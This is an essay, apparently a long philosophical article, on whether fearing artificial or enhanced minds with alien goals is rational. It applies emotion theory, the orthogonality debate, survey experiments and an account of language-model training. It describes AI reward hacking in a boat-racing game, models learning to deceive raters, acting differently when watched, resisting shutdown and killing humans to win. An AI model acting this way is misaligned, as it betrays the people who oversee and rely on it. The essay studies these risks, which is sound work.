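# Whether It Is Rational to Fear Artificial or Enhanced Minds with Alien Goals

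## What is feared, and what makes a fear rational

People who fear artificial or enhanced minds with alien goals worry that machines, or people altered to think far better than anyone now alive, will pursue ends that humans do not share and harm humans in the process. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and in 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected thinking machines to take control at some stage. For decades the worry was mostly confined to fiction and a few specialists. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety gathered signatures for a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount both episodes in *AI going rogue?*, a critical review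 of the academic literature, and regard much of the fear as speculation. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the main arguments, report that a growing number of philosophers share the fear.

### The minds and their goals

Artificial minds are AI systems able to plan and act across many kinds of task. Such a system need not be conscious for the fear to be rational. As Bales and colleagues state the argument, the worry depends on whether a system is very good at the tasks that help an agent gain power, an ability they suggest calling "supercapability" rather than intelligence. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers they read tie the loss of human control to machine consciousness, sentience or moral feeling. They fairly call that link speculative, but the argument does not rely on it.

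An enhanced mind is a human mind that technology has raised well beyond the normal range, such as through gene editing before birth, a drug far stronger than today's stimulants, or an implant that takes over part of the thinking. Enough enhancement would produce a posthuman, a being descended from humans or made out of them whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Nobody has produced one yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade the person who did it from the fear that posthumans would threaten everyone else. Alien goals bear mainly on the second fear. An enhanced person starts out with a human childhood and human attachments, while an AI system starts out with whatever its training has put there.

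By December 2026, AI systems can already do some things that no human had managed. On 8 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company formulated its results in full in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files of the proof without an error and confirming it with a second, independently written checker. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026)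 quotes an announcement in which the Lean community declared its "full confidence" in the result. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, adds that the abilities relevant to AI research itself are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A superintelligence would have to greatly outperform the best humans across nearly all kinds of thinking, which is more than these systems have done, but the claim that a machine could surpass the best humans at something difficult no longer needs arguing.

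People fear both what a capable mind could do and what it might want. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Money is an instrumental goal for most people but a final goal for a miser. Saying that a machine wants something can mean only that it reliably steers towards some result and finds new routes when the old ones close. The claim that advanced AI will have goals, even in this thin sense, is an assumption. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler, who argues that engineers could and should build very capable systems without goals.

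Alien goals are final goals that humans do not share and would not endorse on reflection. The definition includes reflection because people can come to endorse goals they did not share at first. In many societies, hardly anyone once wanted to abolish slavery, but their descendants came to endorse abolition. A mind that was ahead of us in that way would disturb many people without having alien goals.

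Goals can be alien to different degrees. The least alien are those of a mind that wants power, wealth or survival for itself. Everyone knows this motive from history or from themselves, and the goal is alien only in that nobody else wants this particular mind to prevail. Examples would be a dictator with an enhanced memory or an AI system that put its own continued operation above everything else.

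Goals that resemble a human value but miss its point are further from our own. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then his food turned to gold when he tried to eat. Bales and colleagues pair the legend with a real case from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted their system to win races but rewarded it for the points it scored along the way, so it learned to steer in circles, collecting points endlessly. A far more capable system that pursued smiling faces instead of happiness would have made the same kind of substitution, but its actions would affect people rather than the score in a game.

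Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is an extreme case, a mind whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. No human wants that for its own sake, and reflection seems unlikely to change anyone's mind. Such a mind would give no weight to people, though it need not hate them.

How alien a mind's goals are does not determine how dangerous it is. A mind whose final goal was to do nothing would be stranger than any tyrant but much safer to live with, while the desire to rule is familiar and has led to many deaths. Strangeness alone is therefore a poor reason for fear. Olson (2023), in a review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, raises the example of xenophobia, a tendency to fear outsiders that may run deep in human beings but that critical reflection may undermine. The same criticism would apply to fearing artificial or enhanced minds merely because they are unlike us, so the fear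 worth examining is that they would cause harm.

### Four standards for a fear

People who call this fear irrational seldom specify what is wrong with it, and several things could be. The philosophy of emotion offers useful ways to distinguish them. In particular, *Rational Sentimentalism*, by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, holds that an emotion can be right or wrong about its object.

A fear is *fitting* when its object really is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on emotion gives the example of a swimmer who fears the shark alongside her. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025) describes parents who tell a child not to be afraid of monsters under the bed. They mean that the fear is not fitting, because there are no monsters. A fear is *warranted* when the frightened person's evidence supports it, whether or not the danger is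 real. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a swimmer meets a lifelike replica of a shark, which harmless marine biologists are steering by remote control. Her fear is warranted because the replica looks like a real shark, but it is not fitting because she is in no danger.

A fear is *proportionate* when its strength matches the probability and size of the harm. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, counts this as part of fit, but it is useful to separate the two because a person can be right that something is dangerous and wrong about how dangerous it is. Mason also argues convincingly that a fear's strength includes more than the person's estimate of the danger. In his example, Tony correctly sees that something is mildly dangerous, yet he can attend to nothing else and would do almost anything to get away from it. His fear is excessive even though his estimate is accurate. Conversely,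 someone who sincerely puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten, but gives it no thought or effort, has too little fear for their own beliefs.

Lastly, a fear is *useful* when it leads the person to act in their own interests. The encyclopedia calls this strategic rationality and distinguishes it from accuracy. Its example of failure is a man in a burning house. He has every reason to be afraid, but he panics, ignores the fireman's directions and runs through the nearest door into the only part of the house without an exit.

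A fear can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a large, friendly dog barks and throws itself against a sound fence, fear of it does not fit, because the dog poses no danger. Whether the fear is warranted depends on the evidence of the person who feels it. A stranger who rounds the corner and hears snarling a metre away has, for a second or two, good evidence of danger, so a jolt of fear is warranted. A neighbour who has fed the dog for years has no such evidence. If the stranger sees the fence, learns about the dog and then avoids the street for a month, the fear is out of proportion to both the danger and the evidence. It could still do some good if it kept a toddler away from other dogs that bite.

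Suppose gas is filling a house and nobody can smell it because the added odorant has failed. Fear would fit, since an explosion could kill the whole family, but it would not have warrant, because nobody has any sign of the leak. An uncle who becomes afraid because of his horoscope is right only by luck. The others, who go on eating, are reasoning correctly even though they are in mortal danger. An alarm from a gas detector would change what they ought to feel, though the danger would be the same. Fear is useful if it sends everyone into the garden, but panic that makes someone fumble for the light switch may set off the explosion.

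Fear of flying is the hardest of these cases. The encyclopedia calls it unfitting because accidents are so rare. Olson points out that sufferers often accept that a plane crash is far less likely than a car crash, yet remain afraid. Their fear conflicts with their own judgement, unlike the fear of someone who believes flying is dangerous. So whether a person stays afraid or calm is not evidence of how dangerous something is. The fear also increases the traveller's risk if it leads them to drive instead.

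Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, describes danger as a "non-trivial" probability, greater than zero and smaller than one, of harm to something valued. Planes sometimes crash, and the people in them usually have a great deal to lose, so the numerical range alone would make every flight dangerous. Blatter avoids this result by adding that fear does not fit a harm that is as good as impossible, but this leaves open how improbable such a harm must be.

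D'Arms takes up this difficulty in an interview with Emotion Researcher, *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*. He observes that a person can choke on a cherry, and a madman can attack anyone who steps outside. If that made cherries and pavements dangerous, everything would be dangerous and the word would be useless. A danger has to be "sufficiently likely and sufficiently bad", but D'Arms doubts that it makes sense to ask how likely and how bad without reference to fear. He imagines a rational visitor who feels no emotions. The visitor would understand harms and their probabilities, and would adjust its conduct to the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. It would give a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths the same weight as one certain death. But it would be puzzled about why humans draw a line somewhere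 on this continuum and call everything above it dangerous. D'Arms answers that the line marks what merits fear. In his example, parents can agree on how likely heading the ball in children's football is to cause concussion, and on the damage concussion does, and still disagree about whether the game is dangerous.

Not everyone accepts that the line depends on our emotions in this way. Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges the claim that any account of when fear is fitting must refer to fear itself. But the football example holds whichever side is right, and it applies directly to AI. Some disagreements over whether advanced AI is dangerous are about the facts, such as what goals these systems will have or how well engineers can control them. In others, the two sides could agree on the probability and the size of the loss but disagree about how large a risk has to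 be before it deserves fear, and more evidence about AI would not settle that.

No one in 2026 can check whether fear of alien minds fits, as the swimmer could by looking more closely at the shark, because that would require knowing what minds not yet made will want and do. But we can already judge whether the fear is warranted and proportionate, because those standards depend on evidence and argument that exist today.

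A fear can be useful or harmful whether or not it is accurate. D'Arms and Jacobson gave the name "moralistic fallacy" to the mistake of inferring that an emotion is inaccurate from the fact that it would be bad to feel it. D'Arms gives the example of a cutting joke about a friend, which may be funny even if a loyal friend ought not to laugh at it. A similar mistake is common in the debate about AI, where people judge whether a fear is accurate by its practical effects. Bareis and colleagues argue that talk of existential risk is bad for the regulation of harms that AI does now. If they are right, people may have reason to voice the fear less, but this doesn't show whether the danger exists. Nor does the fact that the fear brings money to safety research.

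### Fear, belief and alarmism

Fearing something is different from believing that it will happen. Everyday English can obscure this, since "I fear we have missed the train" is usually a polite way to state a belief. Blatter's account separates the two by treating fear as a response to uncertain harm. If a loss has already happened and the person knows it, sadness fits better. If a future harm is guaranteed, dread or despair may fit better, though Blatter grants that this is more controversial. A person can therefore fear a harm while believing that it probably won't happen, just as people buckle seat belts on journeys they expect to survive.

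This matters because critics of the fear often argue against a prediction of doom. Bales and colleagues describe a wide range of opinion. A small and vocal group thinks human extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI. Others think catastrophe is unlikely, but that even a small chance of it is worth understanding and reducing. Still others doubt that the risk is high enough to warrant even that. A good argument that catastrophe is unlikely would refute the first group but not the second, which already accepts that conclusion.

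Blatter describes an investor whose broker calls to say that the market has crashed, but the phone dies before she can say whether the investor's own shares fell too. The money is already either lost or safe, so no objective chance remains, yet the investor's fear is plainly reasonable. Blatter concludes that whether fear is warranted should depend on the degree of belief the evidence justifies, whatever the objective chances may be. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that finished training last week. It either has goals that would set it against people or it does not, and the uncertainty lies entirely with the people who have to decide what to do with it. Their fear is still warranted if their evidence gives the bad possibility real weight.

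Alarmism is holding or spreading a fear stronger than the evidence supports. Being wrong about the danger is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A man who fears a gas explosion only because of his horoscope is an alarmist even if his house is full of gas. A swimmer who screams at a convincing replica shark raises a false alarm but is not an alarmist, because the fear fit the evidence. Complacency is the opposite fault, a fear weaker than the evidence supports, and it deserves the same scrutiny.

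Bareis and colleagues come close to making a general accusation of alarmism. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 items on catastrophic or uncontrollable AI, narrowed these to 81 peer-reviewed papers, and read those for hidden assumptions and rhetoric. They report bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and a habit of describing machines as rivals with human traits. They also quote the phrase "wishful worries" for distant problems that would be nice to have compared with the agonies of the present.

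The finding should lower anyone's confidence in a fear that relies on those papers, but it is weaker evidence that the fear is entirely unwarranted. The best argument for the fear could be good even if the average one is poor. Bareis and colleagues reviewed only journal literature, though they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their review also doesn't cover the past two years, in which AI has advanced a great deal. And they hold that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are, which is a reason to examine the argument one claim at a time.

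### The claims the fear depends on

Bales and colleagues set out the argument for AI as a series of questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy systems that carried such a risk. They advise readers to look for plausibility in the answers, and not for proof. Stated broadly enough to cover enhanced humans as well, the fear rests on these claims:

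1. Alien goals are possible in a highly capable mind. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, is the usual defence of this. If great intelligence brought good values with it, the fear would fail here.
2. Such goals would actually arise. A great many minds are possible that nobody will ever make. For AI the claim concerns training and what it leaves behind; for enhanced humans, who begin with human goals, it concerns whether greater ability would pull them away from the rest of us.
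3. Minds with such goals would do harm. They would need both a reason to act against people and the means to succeed, and the mind that wants to do nothing shows that the reason does not follow from alienness alone.
4. The harm is probable enough to merit fear. Claims 2 and 3 form a chain, so their probabilities multiply, in the way that Blatter multiplies the chance that the market crashed by the chance of ruin if it did. The estimates that people offer for AI vary enormously, and the football example is a reminder that an agreed figure would still leave the threshold to argue over.
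5. The outcome would be bad. Extinction against everyone's will looks like an easy case. A slow handover to posthumans whom their ancestors might have admired is less easy, and a person who thought such successors worthier than ourselves could accept every other claim on this list and feel no fear at all.

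## Whether a highly intelligent mind could have alien goals

The claim that a highly capable mind could have alien goals rests mainly on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) put in its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at every point.

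### What the thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom or good judgement about what is worth wanting. The thesis is only a claim about what is logically possible. It implies nothing about which goals are common among intelligent minds, or which goals a given way of building them would produce. Bostrom adds in a note that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent.

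The "more or less" in the thesis allows for exceptions. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls the thesis false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too unwieldy to use. An agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly act on it. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal that is simple enough to use and does not refer to their own intelligence. The exceptions offer little reassurance, since this version still allows goals such as maximising paperclips and seizing power.

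Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that the thesis may be stronger than the argument for danger needs, since that argument requires only that a superintelligence could have bad goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a modest version, on which training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good. To refute this version, a critic would have to show that a highly intelligent mind could not have any bad goals, and not merely that it could not have some of them.

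### Reasons to accept it

One argument that a highly intelligent mind could have alien goals draws on the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* explains that this view rests on a difference between beliefs and desires. A person should change a belief that does not fit the world, but has a reason to change the world when it does not fit a desire. A driver who learns that a bridge is closed stops wanting to take that road, but still wants to get home. On Hume's view, a paperclip maximiser that learned more about the world would likewise change its methods and keep its goal.

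Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, any one of three possibilities would be enough for the thesis to hold. A strong enough desire might outweigh those beliefs, a very intelligent mind might never form them, or engineers might build a mind so unlike ours that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

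Bostrom also argues that human minds occupy a small part of the range of possible minds. Even people who seem as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have brains that are nearly identical in structure. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noticed that old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. These pictures assumed that a nonhuman creature would find women attractive. A real extraterrestrial would probably care about food, injury and its young because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

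This corrects a bad habit of imagination, but it doesn't prove that a highly intelligent mind could have alien goals. Someone who doesn't know Euclid's proof can imagine a largest prime number, although there is none. The idea of a superintelligent sand-counter might likewise contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed.

Armstrong tries to close this gap by describing how such minds could come about. He begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that can pursue any reward signal equally well. No real computer could run AIXI, but suppose an agent with its powers tried to design a mind that could run in our world and would pursue some strange goal. If it would succeed, such a mind is possible, even though its designer is not. Anyone who denies the thesis has to explain why a designer with unlimited time and intelligence would fail.

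His argument from oracles is more persuasive because it doesn't require an impossible designer. An oracle is a superintelligence that only answers questions, such as what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose engineers connected one to a system of ordinary human ability whose goal was to make paperclips. The second system could ask the oracle about each action available to it and choose the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together the two would behave like a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Rulers have long used brilliant advisers in much this way, without their own aims improving as a result. A critic who denies that such a system is possible has to say that nobody could build an oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

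Human beings provide some evidence too. Armstrong observes that eminent scientists have included the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. This is most relevant to enhanced humans, since it suggests that making a cruel person more intelligent need not make them kind. The evidence is limited because all these people fall within the narrow range of human ability, and a connection between intelligence and goodness might appear only far above it.

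Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. Under "convergence", every superintelligence that humans could build would end up with one of a small set of goals. Under "incompleteness", large categories of goals would be impossible for a superintelligence to have. He admits that his arguments work less well against incompleteness. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that he argues only against a needlessly strong form of convergence. The objection is fair if the question is which goals are likely, since a critic could claim only that most superintelligences would develop decent goals. But anyone who thinks alien goals are impossible has to defend a view as strong as the one Armstrong attacks.

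### Whether an intelligent mind would reconsider its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis, under the right interpretation, but deny that it supports the fear. They reconstruct the argument for existential risk with two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A mind that escaped human control would need general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it. The second premise, which is the orthogonality thesis, holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

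Müller and Cannon use chess as an example. A chess program that considers only the board threatens nobody. The chess computer in stories about AI risk is dangerous because it can think outside the game, about its electricity supply or the people who might switch it off. But an adult playing against a child can also think outside the game, and may decide that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine would be capable of the first kind of thought and not the second. They imagine an enormously improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system. In the usual story, it works out that it cannot win if it is turned off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but never that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

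Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could consider every one of these thoughts but might not accept them, because intelligence also helps a mind reject what is false. For example, a more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If the Go player can understand "more important" only as "leading to more wins", it will judge, correctly by its own standard, that nothing is more important than winning.

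A mind reflecting on its goals also needs a standard for comparing them. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. While it is deciding, it still wants paperclips, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and it usually keeps the goal it has. It would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips, for example if a more powerful machine threatened to smash it and destroy every paperclip in sight, but offered to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it changed.

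Müller and Cannon can point out that people do revise their goals after reflection, and then act on the new ones. Dung answers that people never revise basic drives such as the drive to eat, and that a machine's final goals may resemble these. He adds that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect. Häggström offers a more illuminating explanation, which is that people seldom know exactly what they want, and much of what looks like choosing a new final goal may be discovering what they already wanted. A lawyer who becomes a teacher after months of thought, for example, will usually explain the change by pointing to something they already cared about.

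Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible and that the machine judges what is "better" only by its own goal. His reply would fail if there were an objective standard of better and worse that would motivate any mind intelligent enough to see it, since the paperclip maximiser could then use that standard. Müller and Cannon have good grounds for saying that a general intelligence could question its goals. But they need moral truths of this kind to support the further claim that it would abandon the bad ones.

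### Whether knowing the moral truth would be enough

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) infers that, if such truths are discoverable, superintelligences are much more likely than humans to discover them. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that an AI system that was a moral agent would adopt the objective values whatever its designers wanted, and would have a duty to disobey orders that conflicted with those values.

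Moral truths would rule out alien goals only if they exist, any sufficiently intelligent mind can learn them, and learning them compels the mind to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The third condition is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected.

Philosophers have not settled these questions. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. On internalism, 41% accepted or leaned towards it and 45% leaned the other way. Multiplying 65% by 41% would probably overstate support for holding both views because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

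Dung then grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and denies that it helps. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give sound moral advice, but have no motivation at all to do what she says people ought to do. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist, only that she is making genuine moral judgements when she says "I ought", since they think a genuine judgement would motivate her. Their theory affects only how we describe her. Similarly, a superintelligence might declare that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

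This reply works against internalism as a theory of what counts as a moral judgement. But followers of Immanuel Kant make the more substantial claim that some things really are worth wanting, and that the desires of rational beings would converge as their knowledge grew.

Bostrom answers them with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still predict and plan flawlessly. A superintelligence might likewise be superb at reaching its goals but lack whatever else a mind needs to grasp moral truths or be moved by them. To rule this out, the Kantian would have to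 show that nobody can have the planning skill without the moral insight. None of these writers shows either that or the opposite. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but recommends giving it some probability between zero and one, in which case it lowers the risk without removing it.

Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in a later book, raised the possibility that the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would have reason to convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure. Oxford University Press' essay similarly warns that minds designed to be friendly might one day discover that humans do not matter. If people would endorse such goals after enough reflection, the goals are not alien in the sense used here, but they would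 be just as deadly.

### Whether intelligence and values develop together

The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, suspects that moral sensitivity and general intelligence depend on each other as they develop. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a system that became highly intelligent would normally also become responsive to moral considerations, and engineers could not easily remove this responsiveness without damaging its other abilities.

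Dung replies that skill at moral reasoning is different from having moral goals. A superintelligence could give the best answers to moral questions without caring about them, and it would have no motive to start caring. In a short summary of his paper, Dung compares it to a footballer who wants their team to win. If the player came to want something else, they might join the opponents, which would make their team less likely to win. Dung's reply does not fully answer Railton, whose "responsiveness" may include being moved by moral considerations as well as noticing them. But Railton argues only that a superintelligence would probably be moral, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

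Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a more ambitious argument of this kind. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival. A bitter taste is both a prediction that a berry may be poisonous and a reason to spit it out. Values also filter for what deserves attention. A mind without such filters would run into the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every consequence that might be relevant. Even in chess, which is far more restricted than the real world, about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns produce some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

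Heylighen thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid this problem by learning human values along with human knowledge. They generate text by predicting what would plausibly come next, based on an enormous amount of human writing. A model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory would not suggest human flesh as a raw material, since nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models. By contrast, a machine devoted to a single goal could never finish listing the possible obstacles to it, such as rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

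Heylighen's own wording suggests that this argument, even if it succeeded completely, would make alien goals unlikely rather than impossible. He calls the separation of intelligence from values "highly unrealistic". He argues that forcing a language model to pursue one goal regardless of everything else would make it less creative and more prone to exploit loopholes, and that it seems "astronomically unlikely" that such a system could achieve what it would need to exterminate humanity. These are reasons not to build a single-goal machine and to expect it to fail, but they do not show that nobody could build one.

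The chess figures do not show it either. As Müller and Cannon note, game-playing systems already far surpass human players, and their only goal is to win. They do not need to examine every sequence of moves because they have learned which ones are worth examining. So an intelligent mind does need filters, but the filters can all serve one goal. Heylighen could answer that shortcuts learned in a game do not carry over to an open world, which is a good reason to think a broadly capable single-goal mind would be hard to build. But such a mind would not need the best possible plan to be dangerous, only a better one than the people trying to stop it have.

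Even if every highly intelligent mind must have many values, they need not be ours. Evolution fits an animal's values to its own way of life. A cuckoo chick that pushes its host's eggs out of the nest acts on values that evolved together with its abilities, just as the host's values did. Heylighen himself traces wars and coups to the drive for dominance that evolution gave humans. A mind with a rich and flexible set of values could therefore still want power above all, or want things that no human wants.

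The argument is stronger as a claim about probability. A system that learned to think from human writing probably starts out closer to human values than a mind picked at random from Bostrom's graph. How much closer depends on how training changes it. Human writing also contains the reasoning of swindlers and tyrants, as well as condemnations of them.

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, compares these positions by imagining that a mind's final goals change as it reflects, until they settle. They could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but would always settle on the goals that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. Between these extremes, they might be able to settle in only a limited number of places. Railton and Heylighen give reasons to believe in some such limit, but neither shows that only good goals lie within it. Alien goals therefore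 look possible in a highly intelligent mind, though this is not proven, and the single-minded paperclip maximiser may be one of the less likely examples.

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Many people seem to expect intelligent minds to be good. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested this in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. The participants in the five main studies were all from the UK. In one study, 695 people read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or an AI system called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in intelligence, then judged how moral he or it was likely to be. Both Tom and OmegaAI got higher moral ratings when described as highly intelligent.

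In another study, 739 people read about either a person named Tom or an AI named OmegaAI, who started out low in either intelligence or morality. A breakthrough, which for Tom was a pill, then dramatically raised that trait. When the breakthrough raised intelligence, participants expected morality to rise too, and they expected it to rise about 0.9 points more for the AI than for Tom on a seven-point scale.

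This could be a sensible inference if "moral" meant only "good at understanding morality". Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence (such as knowing the norms and predicting harm) from moral motivation (such as wanting to help people and avoid hurting them). They also told participants to treat intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Among 353 people, after allowing for other factors, the description of intelligence explained about half of the remaining variation in competence ratings and 16% in motivation ratings. In a further study of 362 people, participants expected both Tom and the AI to be more morally motivated after a sudden rise in intelligence. The effect size was 0.56 for Tom and 1.07 for the AI; researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Trust in the AI rose by a similar amount (1.05),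 while trust in Tom hardly changed.

In the last study, 365 people said directly what they thought a large increase in intelligence would change. They expected Tom and the AI to become more morally motivated by about the same amount, but they also expected the AI to become more dangerous. Across the studies, greater intelligence sometimes made the AI seem more dangerous, sometimes made no difference, and once made it seem very slightly safer. So people who expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral may still fear it.

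The experiments show what people believe about imaginary agents, but they cannot show whether the orthogonality thesis is true. The participants' guess is not foolish, since Myers and Everett acknowledge growing evidence that more capable AI systems agree better with human moral judgements. However, they attribute this largely to companies' work to make the systems safe, rather than to intelligence itself. If that is correct, someone who trusts a new system because it is clever may often be right today, but would be wrong about an equally clever system whose makers had skipped that work.

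## Whether training gives AI systems alien goals

Even if alien goals are possible, whether AI systems develop them depends on how companies make those systems. Nearly all of the most capable systems today are language models that go through the same few stages of training.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless.

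In the first stage, pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and measure its error at each word. The error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.2, the error at that word is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the error, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.25 the next time, the error falls to about 1.39. After trillions of such corrections, the model can continue a sermon, a recipe or a threat, with no evident preference among them.

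Developers then turn this mimic into an assistant by training it on sample conversations and then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters or an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. After training, a company can still give the model a goal through written instructions, without changing its parameters.

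An AI model's goals could come from the characters it learned to imitate in its training text, from habits that earned high reward in training, or from its instructions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) is mostly concerned with the second source. It argues that systems trained like today's best models could learn to deceive people for higher reward and acquire goals that conflict with human interests.

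A training score depends on what the model did, not on why. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a dialogue with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer Scott Alexander compares this to parents punishing a child for stealing. The child may learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and will behave the same way in either case while a parent is watching.

### The analogy with evolution

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would have strange preferences and kill everyone. An online supplement to the book, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to …?*, gives the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might care about red barns, but it might equally like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its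 owner's approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a system that was far more intelligent and no longer limited to painting barns.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that such a gap opens is human history. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave descendants, and it produced people who want sex, sweet food and company. For a long time those desires led to children fairly reliably. Then people invented contraception, and birth rates fell. Sperm banks gave men the chance to have hundreds of offspring, yet few men hurried to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares also polled more than 1,500 people online about an imaginary bargain in which they would pay one dollar and a million children would each be born with one of their chromosomes. About 49% refused, although this would be genetically equivalent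 to having tens of thousands of children. The poll was partly a joke, and they advise against taking it seriously, but few people would need it to accept the point.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly at odds with ours. The barn example supports only the weaker claim that an AI's good behaviour in training doesn't establish its motive. Their near-certainty also requires training to resemble evolution closely.

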